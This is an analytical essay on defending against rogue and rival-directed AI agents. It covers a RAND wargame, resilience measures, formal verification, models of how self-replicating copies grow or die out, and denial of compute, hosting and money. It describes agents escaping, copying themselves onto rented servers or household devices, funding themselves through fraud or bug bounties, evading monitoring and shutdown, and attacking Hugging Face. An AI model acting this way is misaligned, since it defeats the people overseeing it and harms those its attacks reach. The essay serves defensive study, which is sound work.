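The players' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China for a rogue agent's attack could therefore spend the first week preparing for a conflict with China instead of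 working with it to contain the agent.

They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of essential infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. This is a major advantage of resilience over interdiction, because a counterattack has to hit the right target, while a hospital's backups work equally well against China, terrorists or a rogue agent.

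In the second half, all four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to get companies to shut down only those. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government might not be able to trust its own phone calls. In every group, some players thought that defending against similar attacks in the future would probably require AI.

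An exercise like this is good for revealing decisions that officials aren't ready to make. It can't show whether agents could really spread everywhere, because the organizers wrote that into the story. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were responding to that scenario. According to the report, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, not current or former officials. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, wargames also give players a strong bias toward action, which may partly explain why everyone wanted to counterattack. Vermeer also co-wrote the exercise report, so its pessimistic conclusions about counterattacks don't independently confirm his own paper.

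RAND has since used the same method with people closer to real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

### Keeping a hospital open

The backups that the players wanted are one part of resilience. Most of the other parts are old ideas too.

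Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and allowing only the connections between them that people need. An intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer then can't reach the infusion pumps directly. Least privilege similarly limits each account to the access it needs. It would have made the shared credential that the agents stole at Hugging Face much less useful to them.

Offline recovery requires copies of important files that the hospital keeps disconnected from its network, where an intruder can't delete them. At least one copy must also predate the break-in. Given Mandiant's median of 14 days from break-in to detection, a hospital that keeps only two weeks of backups would have no such copy about half the time. If a hospital has 1,000 machines and its staff can rebuild 40 a day, recovery takes 25 days. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which 100 to rebuild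 first, so that they are ready by the third day.

Utilities need a way to work by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers went to the substations, closed the switches manually and restored power within hours. A utility that has removed its manual controls, or no longer employs anyone who can use them, couldn't do that. Paper charts in hospitals are likewise useful only if the nurses have practiced with them.

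None of these measures requires software to recognize an attack or choose a response, and they work even when nobody is watching. AI can still help set them up, for example by suggesting how to divide the network. A highly autonomous defender might weaken them, because it would probably need access to every segment, and an intruder who took control of it would get that access too.

The measures are expensive and inconvenient, though, and companies tend to neglect them until something goes wrong. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments and developers adopt secure-by-design principles, which build in protection from the start. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and argue that the United States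 should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI development takes. Because their strategy doesn't try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down, it is easier to start than a treaty, but the defenses would have to cope with whatever others build.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Engineered pathogens are a much harder test of resilience because backups can't restore people who have died in an epidemic. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can pass that test. His essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, proposes what he calls defensive acceleration. People would deliberately speed up the development of technologies that protect them, especially ones that don't require a central power to run everything.

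In July 2025, Buterin applied this idea to AI 2027, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several coauthors. In its worse ending, an AI that the US government trusts secretly releases a dozen pathogens in 2030, and drones kill the few survivors. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reproduces Buterin's reply and argues with it.

Buterin mainly objects that the AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He suggests that better air filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut a disease's spread to a quarter. Tests that quickly detect infections could cut it to a third of what remained, and stronger immune defenses could divide it by another 1.5. Together these would reduce the spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects roughly 12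 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 brings this down to one or less, so even measles would stop spreading.

These figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. For example, someone isolating at home doesn't benefit from clean air at work. But the approach has advantages for people who want to rely on bounded tools, because an air filter needs no AI and works on a pathogen that nobody has identified. Filters installed before the outbreak also avoid the delay that comes with vaccines.

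Buterin doesn't expect the defenders to win cleanly. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose. This seems reasonable for the AI in the scenario, but the same risk would be less of a deterrent to an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month.

He prefers to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting all the wolves. Hunting every wolf would require global surveillance, and a powerful AI might take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where possible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible.

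Kokotajlo's more serious objection is that nobody would build the defenses in time. In his scenario, the most capable AIs are all hostile and work for companies that have bought or beaten their competitors. The AIs could fund some impressive defensive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them. A friendly AI six months behind them might still lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, replies that a takeover requires factories and other physical equipment that take years to build, so being six months behind might not matter much.

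Buterin accepts that his defenses work only if local authorities control physical security, the AI cannot hack all the defenses at once, and people still want to defend themselves. These conditions fail in Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the government has handed power to the attacker. They are much more likely to hold for an agent that has escaped onto rented servers and has to hide from everyone. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger for rogue agents than for the trusted AI he was writing about.

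### What a security proof leaves out

Buterin also expects computer security to eventually favor defenders, because he thinks developers will be able to find or rule out nearly all important bugs before they release a program. His evidence includes a chart of falling bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile. The chart is rather weak evidence, and a project from October 2026 is better.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs.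 Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Few developers attempted proofs like these before because they took experts years.

A proof of 180 million lines is too long for anyone to read, but a proof-checking program can verify every step. People who don't trust powerful AI can therefore use it for the difficult work without taking its word for the result. They still have to check that the AI proved the right thing.

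According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where test data enters the libraries, and only inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Most hospital computers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions of the libraries those computers run.

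A program can also do something terrible and still finish normally. A proof that Hugging Face's server never crashes wouldn't have stopped it from handing private files to the agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that deciding what to prove and describing the system accurately are now harder than writing the proofs. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) explains that TLA+, a language for checking software designs, can't express some of the properties people want. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

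A proof also wouldn't stop a receptionist from giving a password to a convincing caller. But proofs can permanently remove whole classes of flaws from code that millions of machines share, which helps a great deal against an agent that spreads by breaking into those machines.

### If the agent survives

Resilience can be enough, but only if defenders keep improving it faster than the agent improves its attacks. The usual objection is that a surviving agent can keep trying. If it had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one within 50 years. But if defenders halved the risk every year, starting from the same 1%, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the agent survived.

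The agent might also grow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Buterin said that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, while faster-than-exponential growth widens the leader's advantage. A rogue agent would presumably start far behind. Suppose it has one ten-thousandth of the defenders' computing power. If both sides double their computing power every year, the agent never catches up, but if it doubles every six months while the defenders still take a year, it catches up in about 13 years. But an agent doesn't have to match the defenders to design a pathogen, so it may become dangerous with much less computing power than they have.

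People have lived with hackers for decades, but AI could make attacks harder to withstand. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main constraint was a shortage of human experts, which AI is removing.

The reply to the objection is that defenders need only keep the agent below the level where it does serious harm. A simple model, which treats the agent like a disease, shows how they might do this. Suppose *K* computers share a flaw that the agent can use, each copy makes *b* new copies a day while nearly all of those computers are uninfected, and defenders clean a fraction *r* of the infected computers each day without repairing the flaw. If *b* is larger than *r*, the number of infected computers settles at

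*K* · (1 − *r*/*b*)

If *b* is no larger than *r*, the agent dies out. Repairing computers reduces *K*. It also reduces *b*, because an agent that searches at random finds a vulnerable computer less often.

| What defenders do | Vulnerable computers (*K*) | New copies per day (*b*) | Cleaned per day (*r*) | Infected computers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean some machines | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 10% | 800,000 |
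| Clean twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 600,000 |
| Repair half and clean twice as fast | 500,000 | 0.25 | 20% | 100,000 |
| Repair three quarters | 250,000 | 0.125 | 10% | 50,000 |
| Repair 80% | 200,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0 |

In this example, doubling the effort spent on hunting leaves most of the infections in place, while repairing 80% of the machines eliminates the agent without any faster hunting. Ordinary updates can make those repairs. This result depends on the weak assumption that the agent keeps using the same flaw. If it found a new one every month, more machines would keep becoming vulnerable, and defenders would have to repair them at least as quickly.

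How much defenders need to hunt rogue agents depends on their goal. If they only want to keep losses tolerable, resilience is probably enough against an agent that supports itself through fraud and petty theft. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and judges AI by how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm they cause. On that view, losses from a surviving agent count against AI's benefits, much as shoplifting counts against a shop's profits.

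Whether defenders must stop a rogue agent to avoid a catastrophe depends on what the agent can reach. A hospital can recover from encrypted files, so it can tolerate further attempts. Until filters and screening are in place, nobody can tolerate repeated attempts to make a pathogen, so defenders would have good reason to pursue an agent that was trying to make one, even if the pursuit did a lot of damage.

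Resilience can't guarantee that no hostile agent survives. In the model, an agent can die out only if all its copies are on machines that owners repair or clean. A dormant copy on a forgotten device could survive. So could a copy on a server the agent rents, which it can use without exploiting a security flaw. To remove that copy, someone would have to find the server and get its owner to switch it off.

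## Can rogue agents be denied computing power, hosting and money?

A rogue agent on a rented server has to keep paying for it, so people can sometimes stop the agent without finding it. Banks, cloud companies and payment services can make it harder to open accounts, and they can close suspicious ones. If copies of the agent become expensive or short-lived enough, they die out even if nobody catches them all. These measures are much less effective against an agent that steals its computing power, or one whose host doesn't care who is paying.

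### What an agent needs

An agent's model is a file of weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. Developers keep the weights of their best commercial models on guarded servers, so an agent built on such a model would have to steal its own weights before it could run on other computers. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal anything, because anyone can download the file.

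The agent also needs chips with enough memory to run the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that renting one suitable data-center chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month for each copy. Running a larger model tested in the paper costs $5 to $8 an hour.

An agent could steal this money or earn it. *Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical agent that gets extra computing power inside its laboratory by submitting ordinary-looking requests. It then copies itself to outside servers and pays for more of them with bug bounties, which are rewards companies offer for reports of flaws in their software. A company that pays for a genuine report gets what it paid for, so it has no reason to complain.

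*Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents that consist of a few text files and use a model that somebody else runs. They can copy themselves far more easily than agents that have to move their model's weights, but each copy depends on outside services that can cut it off. According to the essay, these agents are not a likely threat to humanity's existence, but they will probably be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

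Gruetzemacher thinks an AI operating on a global scale would depend on all of the following: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. But an AI could keep running in one region with only some of these, and an agent that gets its money from fraud would not need factories.

### How much of this models can already do

In 2024 METR introduced "rogue replication", the uncontrolled copying of agents, as a distinct class of threat. Since then, models have become much better at replicating, while AI companies have given this ability less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally made it a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic, so it no longer holds up a release.

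*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models separately on obtaining weights, getting onto new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access. The best of seven models passed 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time would pass (1 − 0.93^10 is about 52%). That may be good enough for an agent that can retry freely, but a bank probably won't let one customer submit ten fake passports.

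Models did well at tasks with clear steps, such as using a cloud company's website or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But no model could pass a simple identity check with a forged document and photograph. AISI expected better image generators to change this, so the failure is weak evidence about models in late 2026.

Later results show rapid improvement.

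| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 11 replication tasks | Under 5%, best model of early 2023 | Over 60%, two models by summer 2025 |
| Air and colleagues, Claude | 6%, Opus 4 (May 2025) | 81%, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Air and colleagues, GPT | 0%, GPT-5 (August 2025) | 33%, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |

Air and colleagues tested the whole process at once: a model had to break into another machine and start a working copy of an open-weight model there. Their percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. But refusals offer little protection in the long run, because people can train them out of an open-weight model.

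In a separate demonstration, a small open-weight model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

These results overstate what a model could do on the real internet. The researchers built each target machine with one easy flaw and no other defenses, and told the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding machines that have suitable chips and are easy to break into. AISI likewise judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models struggled to get new computing power and keep it, and that AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

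Newer models would presumably do better, but even the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running on OpenAI's computers. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says AIs have already broken into systems and out of them, but full escape is still hypothetical.

### When copies die out

Suppose each copy of an agent earns enough to start a new one every *T* days and runs for *L* days on average before someone shuts it down. Each copy then produces an average of *L*/*T* successors. If *T* is 30 and *L* is 20, each copy produces about 0.67 successors, and the population shrinks. If *L* is 60 instead, each copy produces 2, and the population grows.

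Defenders can therefore miss some copies, as long as each copy starts fewer than one successor on average. If copies survive for 20 days, the number halves about every 42 days, so 1,000 copies would fall to a handful in about a year. Catching only some copies can also be enough, if it happens early. Suppose copies that nobody notices last 60 days, but hosting companies shut down 60% of all copies almost as soon as they start. The remaining 40% produce 2 successors each, so the average across all copies is 0.8 and the population still dies out.

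One large raid achieves much less than steady pressure. If copies survive for 60 days, their number doubles about every 42 days. A raid that deleted 90% of them would set the population back about four and a half months, and it would then grow as quickly as before.

The average can also be badly misleading. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies use ordinary hosting companies and survive for 20 days. The other ten use a "bulletproof" host, one that ignores complaints and police requests, and survive for 60 days. The average survival time is 20.4 days, which gives 0.68 successors per copy, so the agent appears to be dying out.

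If new copies use the same kind of host as the copy that paid for them, the total at first falls, reaching about 200 after four and a half months. But the ten copies at the bulletproof host have been doubling every 42 days, and the total then starts to rise. After a year there are about 4,400 copies, only about two of them at ordinary companies. An official who tracked only the total would have missed this growth in the early months.

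One safe haven is therefore enough to keep an agent going, provided that copies there at least replace themselves. A haven with only 300 machines would limit the population to 300, but those copies could keep trying to settle elsewhere. How early defenders act also matters. If a single copy produces 2 successors on average, its line still has an even chance of dying out, because the copy may be shut down before it has paid for anything. With ten such copies, the chance that every line dies out is about one in a thousand.

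### Who can cut off what

In the model, defenders can fight a self-funding agent by making new copies more expensive, reducing what each copy earns, or shutting copies down sooner. People and institutions control all the main measures, so software can help without much agency, by advising them and carrying out responses they have authorized in advance.

| Measure | Who controls it | Effect on the agent | Main way around it |
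|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Cloud companies, banks, freelance work sites | New copies cost more | A human accomplice or a hacked account |
| Payment freezes | Banks and some cryptocurrency issuers | Copies earn less | Currencies that no company controls |
| Hosting takedowns | Hosting companies, sometimes under a court order | Copies end sooner | Bulletproof hosts |
| Identity rules for agents | Websites and regulators | Fewer ways to work and trade | Posing as a person |
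| Shutdown systems | The company that runs the agent | Many copies end at once | Moving to someone else's machines |
| Chips that need a license | Chipmakers and governments | Unlicensed chips stop working | Older chips and household devices |

Banks already check who their customers are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites such as Upwork. An agent would then have trouble renting a server and getting paid for honest work.

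Customer checks wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, however, because the agents used the machine of a Modal customer who could have passed any check. Cloud companies would also have to watch for customers' machines that suddenly start behaving differently.

Payment freezes can slow an agent's replication by more than the share of income they block, because the agent has to pay for its server before it can save for a new copy. Suppose a copy earns $72 a day, pays $36 a day for its server and needs $1,080 to set up a successor. It saves $36 a day and can afford a successor after 30 days. If banks block a quarter of its income, it saves only $18 a day and needs 60 days. If they block a third, it saves $12 a day and needs 90 days. A copy that survives for 60 days would then produce 0.67 successors instead of 2, so the population would shrink instead of growing.

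Banks can freeze only money that passes through them. The issuer of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency with a fixed value, may be able to block particular holdings, but Bitcoin has no issuer. AISI found that models were already good at handling cryptocurrency, and if a host accepts it directly, an agent may never need a bank. Freezes can hurt innocent people, since a wrongly frozen account may hold a family's rent. Delaying a suspicious payment for a day would do less harm than closing the account, and would give a person time to review the payment.

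A hosting company can shut down a copy of an agent immediately once someone identifies the machine it runs on, as Modal did after Hugging Face asked for help. Finding the machine is harder, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that tracking down a rogue AI could be effectively impossible. Air and colleagues say that replication leaves signs, such as very large file transfers and unusual activity on chips, but AI companies' everyday work produces the same signs. In their tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent could have a new copy running elsewhere before the hosting company had read a complaint about the first.

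Identity rules would require an agent to show which person or company answers for it. A freelance site could then refuse any agent without such a sponsor. Rogue agents would have a reason to pose as people, so the rules would also have to require proof of humanity. Identity rules might do more to prevent careless releases than to stop rogue agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes copies that keep running after a company thinks it has retired them, and whose actions people can still trace to that company. A company that had to answer for those copies would have a good reason to make sure they had stopped. But the paper puts rogue replication at the edge of what rules for organizations that deploy agents can address.

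Shutdown systems such as OpenAI's and MuleSoft's work only on machines or credentials that the operator controls. They should work well against an agent that consists of text files and relies on a company's model, because the company can cut off every copy that uses the model. But the company has to notice the problem first. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

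These systems matter most when an agent never leaves the company that built it. A METR report that Robert Wiblin discussed in May 2026 found that models could start small rogue deployments inside AI companies. An agent there uses the company's own chips and pays no rent, so banks and outside hosts can't put pressure on it.

AI chips that run only with valid authorization are still mostly a proposal, which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made in 2024. Stolen chips would stop working once their authorization ran out. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but need to become much harder to circumvent, and that every country with access to such chips would have to take part. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests related measures, including tracking shipments, building location checks into chips and verifying that owners have retired obsolete ones.

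A license would do little to stop an agent that rents chips. The cloud company would have a valid license, and the agent would be one customer among thousands. The licensing authority could stop the agent only if it knew which machine to switch off, a problem takedowns share. Licenses are more useful against a group that wants to run thousands of stolen or smuggled chips in its own building.

### Stolen machines and small models

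Financial measures work only against an agent that needs money. An agent that breaks into other people's computers can run there without paying, at least until the owners notice. Computers with powerful chips are hard to find, but small models can run on much cheaper hardware.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) says that the boxes cost about $55 each and that the model ran at 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. A job that required a million tokens would take about a month, and someone might unplug one of the boxes before it finished. An agent this slow might still write fraudulent emails, but it would be bad at hacking.

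In another experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines in a simulated network of such devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but couldn't complete the process. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect a population of such agents to double within days. If it doubled every three days, a clean-up that removed 90% of the copies would be undone in ten days.

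Critics say Anthropic made the test too easy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who points out that the researchers told the model to spread and left the target machines without any login. According to Saxton, the researchers call the results an upper bound and say they don't yet have a full rogue replicator.

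Kurtzer is right that the experiment doesn't show that such an agent could spread today. But it suggests that a data center isn't essential, and many household devices are badly secured. Manufacturers could probably protect these devices best by requiring a login and installing updates automatically, to keep agents out. Once an agent has spread to them, there may be no good way to remove it. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, AI that stays in data centers would be fairly straightforward to shut down, but AI on personal computers probably couldn't be shut down without drastic measures such as turning off parts of the power grid.

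### Accomplices and safe havens

An agent that can't pass an identity check can pay a person to pass it. AISI's conclusion that models would face significant barriers in the banking system applied only to agents without human help. Suppose an accomplice opens ten accounts in their own name for $50 each, one for each new copy of the agent. That would raise the cost of each copy by about 5% in the earlier example, so the checks would hardly slow the agent down.

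Accomplices also make an agent more vulnerable. They can be traced and imprisoned, and they may inform on the agent in exchange for a lighter sentence. Threats that have no effect on an agent may still work on the people it depends on. A bank that finds one of the ten accounts can look for the other nine, so a single discovery could shut down several copies at once.

Safe havens are harder to deal with, because foreign police can't simply switch off a bulletproof host's servers if its own government won't act. But other countries can restrict the host's chip supply, ask network companies to stop carrying its traffic and forbid their banks to send it money. In the earlier example, copies at the bulletproof host survived for 60 days and needed 30 to fund a successor. If these restrictions tripled the price of a server there to $108 a day, a copy that earned $72 a day couldn't pay its own rent.

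Denying a rogue agent these resources works only if it has to buy computing power and hosting like any other customer. A government that wanted the agent to survive could supply the chips and electricity itself, so the agent would not need to earn money.

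## What if a rival state or company directs the autonomous systems?

A government or large company that runs autonomous agents can give them data centers, money and legal protection, so others can't stop them by cutting off their resources, as they might with a rogue agent. But the sponsor has property, customers and a reputation to lose, and it can make promises, so people who have only bounded tools can still sue it, sanction it, threaten it or bargain with it. These methods work better against attacks than against a rival whose agents simply make better products.

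### Suing and bargaining with the owners

The attack on Hugging Face has led to at least two lawsuits against OpenAI. A public interest law group sued in a California court in September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The state of California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to describe all the incidents in detail (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

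Nobody at OpenAI ordered that attack, so the lawsuits will test whether a company must pay for what its agents do on their own. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the law hasn't settled this. A company that orders an attack should be easier to hold responsible, if the victim can prove it gave the order.

Liability deters ordinary harm better than catastrophes. Suppose a company's agents have a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year. That gives it far too little reason to be careful. Lawsuits also do little against a foreign government, because courts usually can't make it pay. Other governments would have to respond with sanctions,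 such as freezing its assets abroad or refusing to sell it chips.

States can also negotiate. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel to China. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American power companies, Chinese officials could use such a channel to explain what had happened before the United States retaliated.

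Two months later, the two presidents agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the time. The agreements show that rivals can talk about AI, but they are weak evidence that either would accept limits the other could check.

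### Copying a rival's strategy

A rival could keep all its promises and still gain power over everyone else, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a reason to think others could keep up. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he imagines that an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, had argued that people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people would keep their 99%.

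This works only if people can copy whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a similar strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", such as money or knowledge that is useful for many goals. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed win in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the second player's strategy.

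Christiano doesn't think the assumption always holds, and lists ways it could fail:

- It may be easier to build AI, and also institutions, for goals that are easy to check. Profit is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether a company's owners still control it.
- Simple goals are easier to coordinate around.
- People have to survive, so they must spend resources on protection that an AI might not need.
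- Some goals may be easier to argue for, which helps whoever holds them if people are easily persuaded.
- Taylor's argument assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. In reality, a rival can threaten to destroy things that both sides could have kept.
- Some people won't try to keep their share, or will hand it to an AI they don't control.

Critics add that an AI that follows its users' wishes will also act on their mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he means broader instructions, such as telling an AI to make money and keep its user in control of the profits. That may answer the critics, but such an instruction is close to an open-ended goal, which a bounded tool can't have. The assumption therefore fails for people who use only bounded tools, at least when a strategy needs constant fresh judgment from the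 machine.

Many strategies don't need an autonomous agent to choose each step. Suppose two companies are testing designs for a medical scanner, and each test takes six hours. One company uses agents that choose the next test immediately, so it runs 28 a week. The other has an engineer choose each test during working hours and might run ten. But the engineer could approve a plan on Monday with a rule for choosing the next test after each result, and ordinary software could then run 28 as well. The second company would fall behind only when a result didn't fit the plan and the equipment sat idle until the engineer came in.

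Even a small disadvantage compounds, though. Suppose people who use only tools start with 99% of the world's resources and increase them by 20% a year. A rival that starts with 1% and grows by 50% a year would catch up in about 21 years. If the rival grew by 26% a year, it would take about 94 years. Whether this exception matters within anyone's lifetime depends on how much growth people give up by staying with tools, which no one has estimated well.

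The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that the assumption could fail even if every AI did what its owner wanted. People who care about beauty or preventing suffering may lose ground to "locust-like" competitors that care only about growth. Limiting an AI for safety also gives up some growth. People who copied such competitors completely might keep their share of the world's resources, but would give up what they wanted the resources for.

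### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that can't match a rival's AI, or doesn't want to, could threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. States would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that prospect should discourage anyone from starting one.

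The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that the strategy aims to stop a project in advance, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible. They suggest that an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without human researchers, would clearly justify sabotage.

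The state making the threat doesn't need autonomous AI of its own. Spies, hackers and missiles can threaten a data center, and the largest data centers give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Bounded tools could help by comparing satellite images or searching for weaknesses in the rival's software. A state that builds only tools also has no superintelligence project for its rival to fear.

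The defender would still have to keep its threats credible. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. A rival's agents might make sabotage harder by fixing the flaws that hackers would have used. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

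A rival's AI progress is already hard to detect. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Spies can also mistake a harmless project, such as a national cloud-computing program, for a superintelligence project. If a state monitors 20 large, harmless projects and has a 5% chance of misjudging each one, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

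Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage, or act in time. One of them, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits. They also think a vague threat can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential systems could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test what would qualify. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that an opponent can safely go right up to an exact limit. But a vague limit makes false alarms more dangerous, because a state may not know which of its projects could provoke an attack.

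The threat of sabotage might not deter a determined rival. RAND's Iskander Rehman and his colleagues observe that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or saboteurs wreck it. Suppose success would be worth *G* to the state and sabotage would cost it an additional *L* in wasted money and damage. Continuing is worthwhile on average unless the chance of sabotage exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 100 and *L* is 20, the chance must exceed 83%. If sanctions raised *L* to 100, it would only have to exceed 50%. Threats of sabotage are therefore more likely to work when combined with other penalties. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival continues, because the rival has to spend money on protection and may choose less alarming methods.

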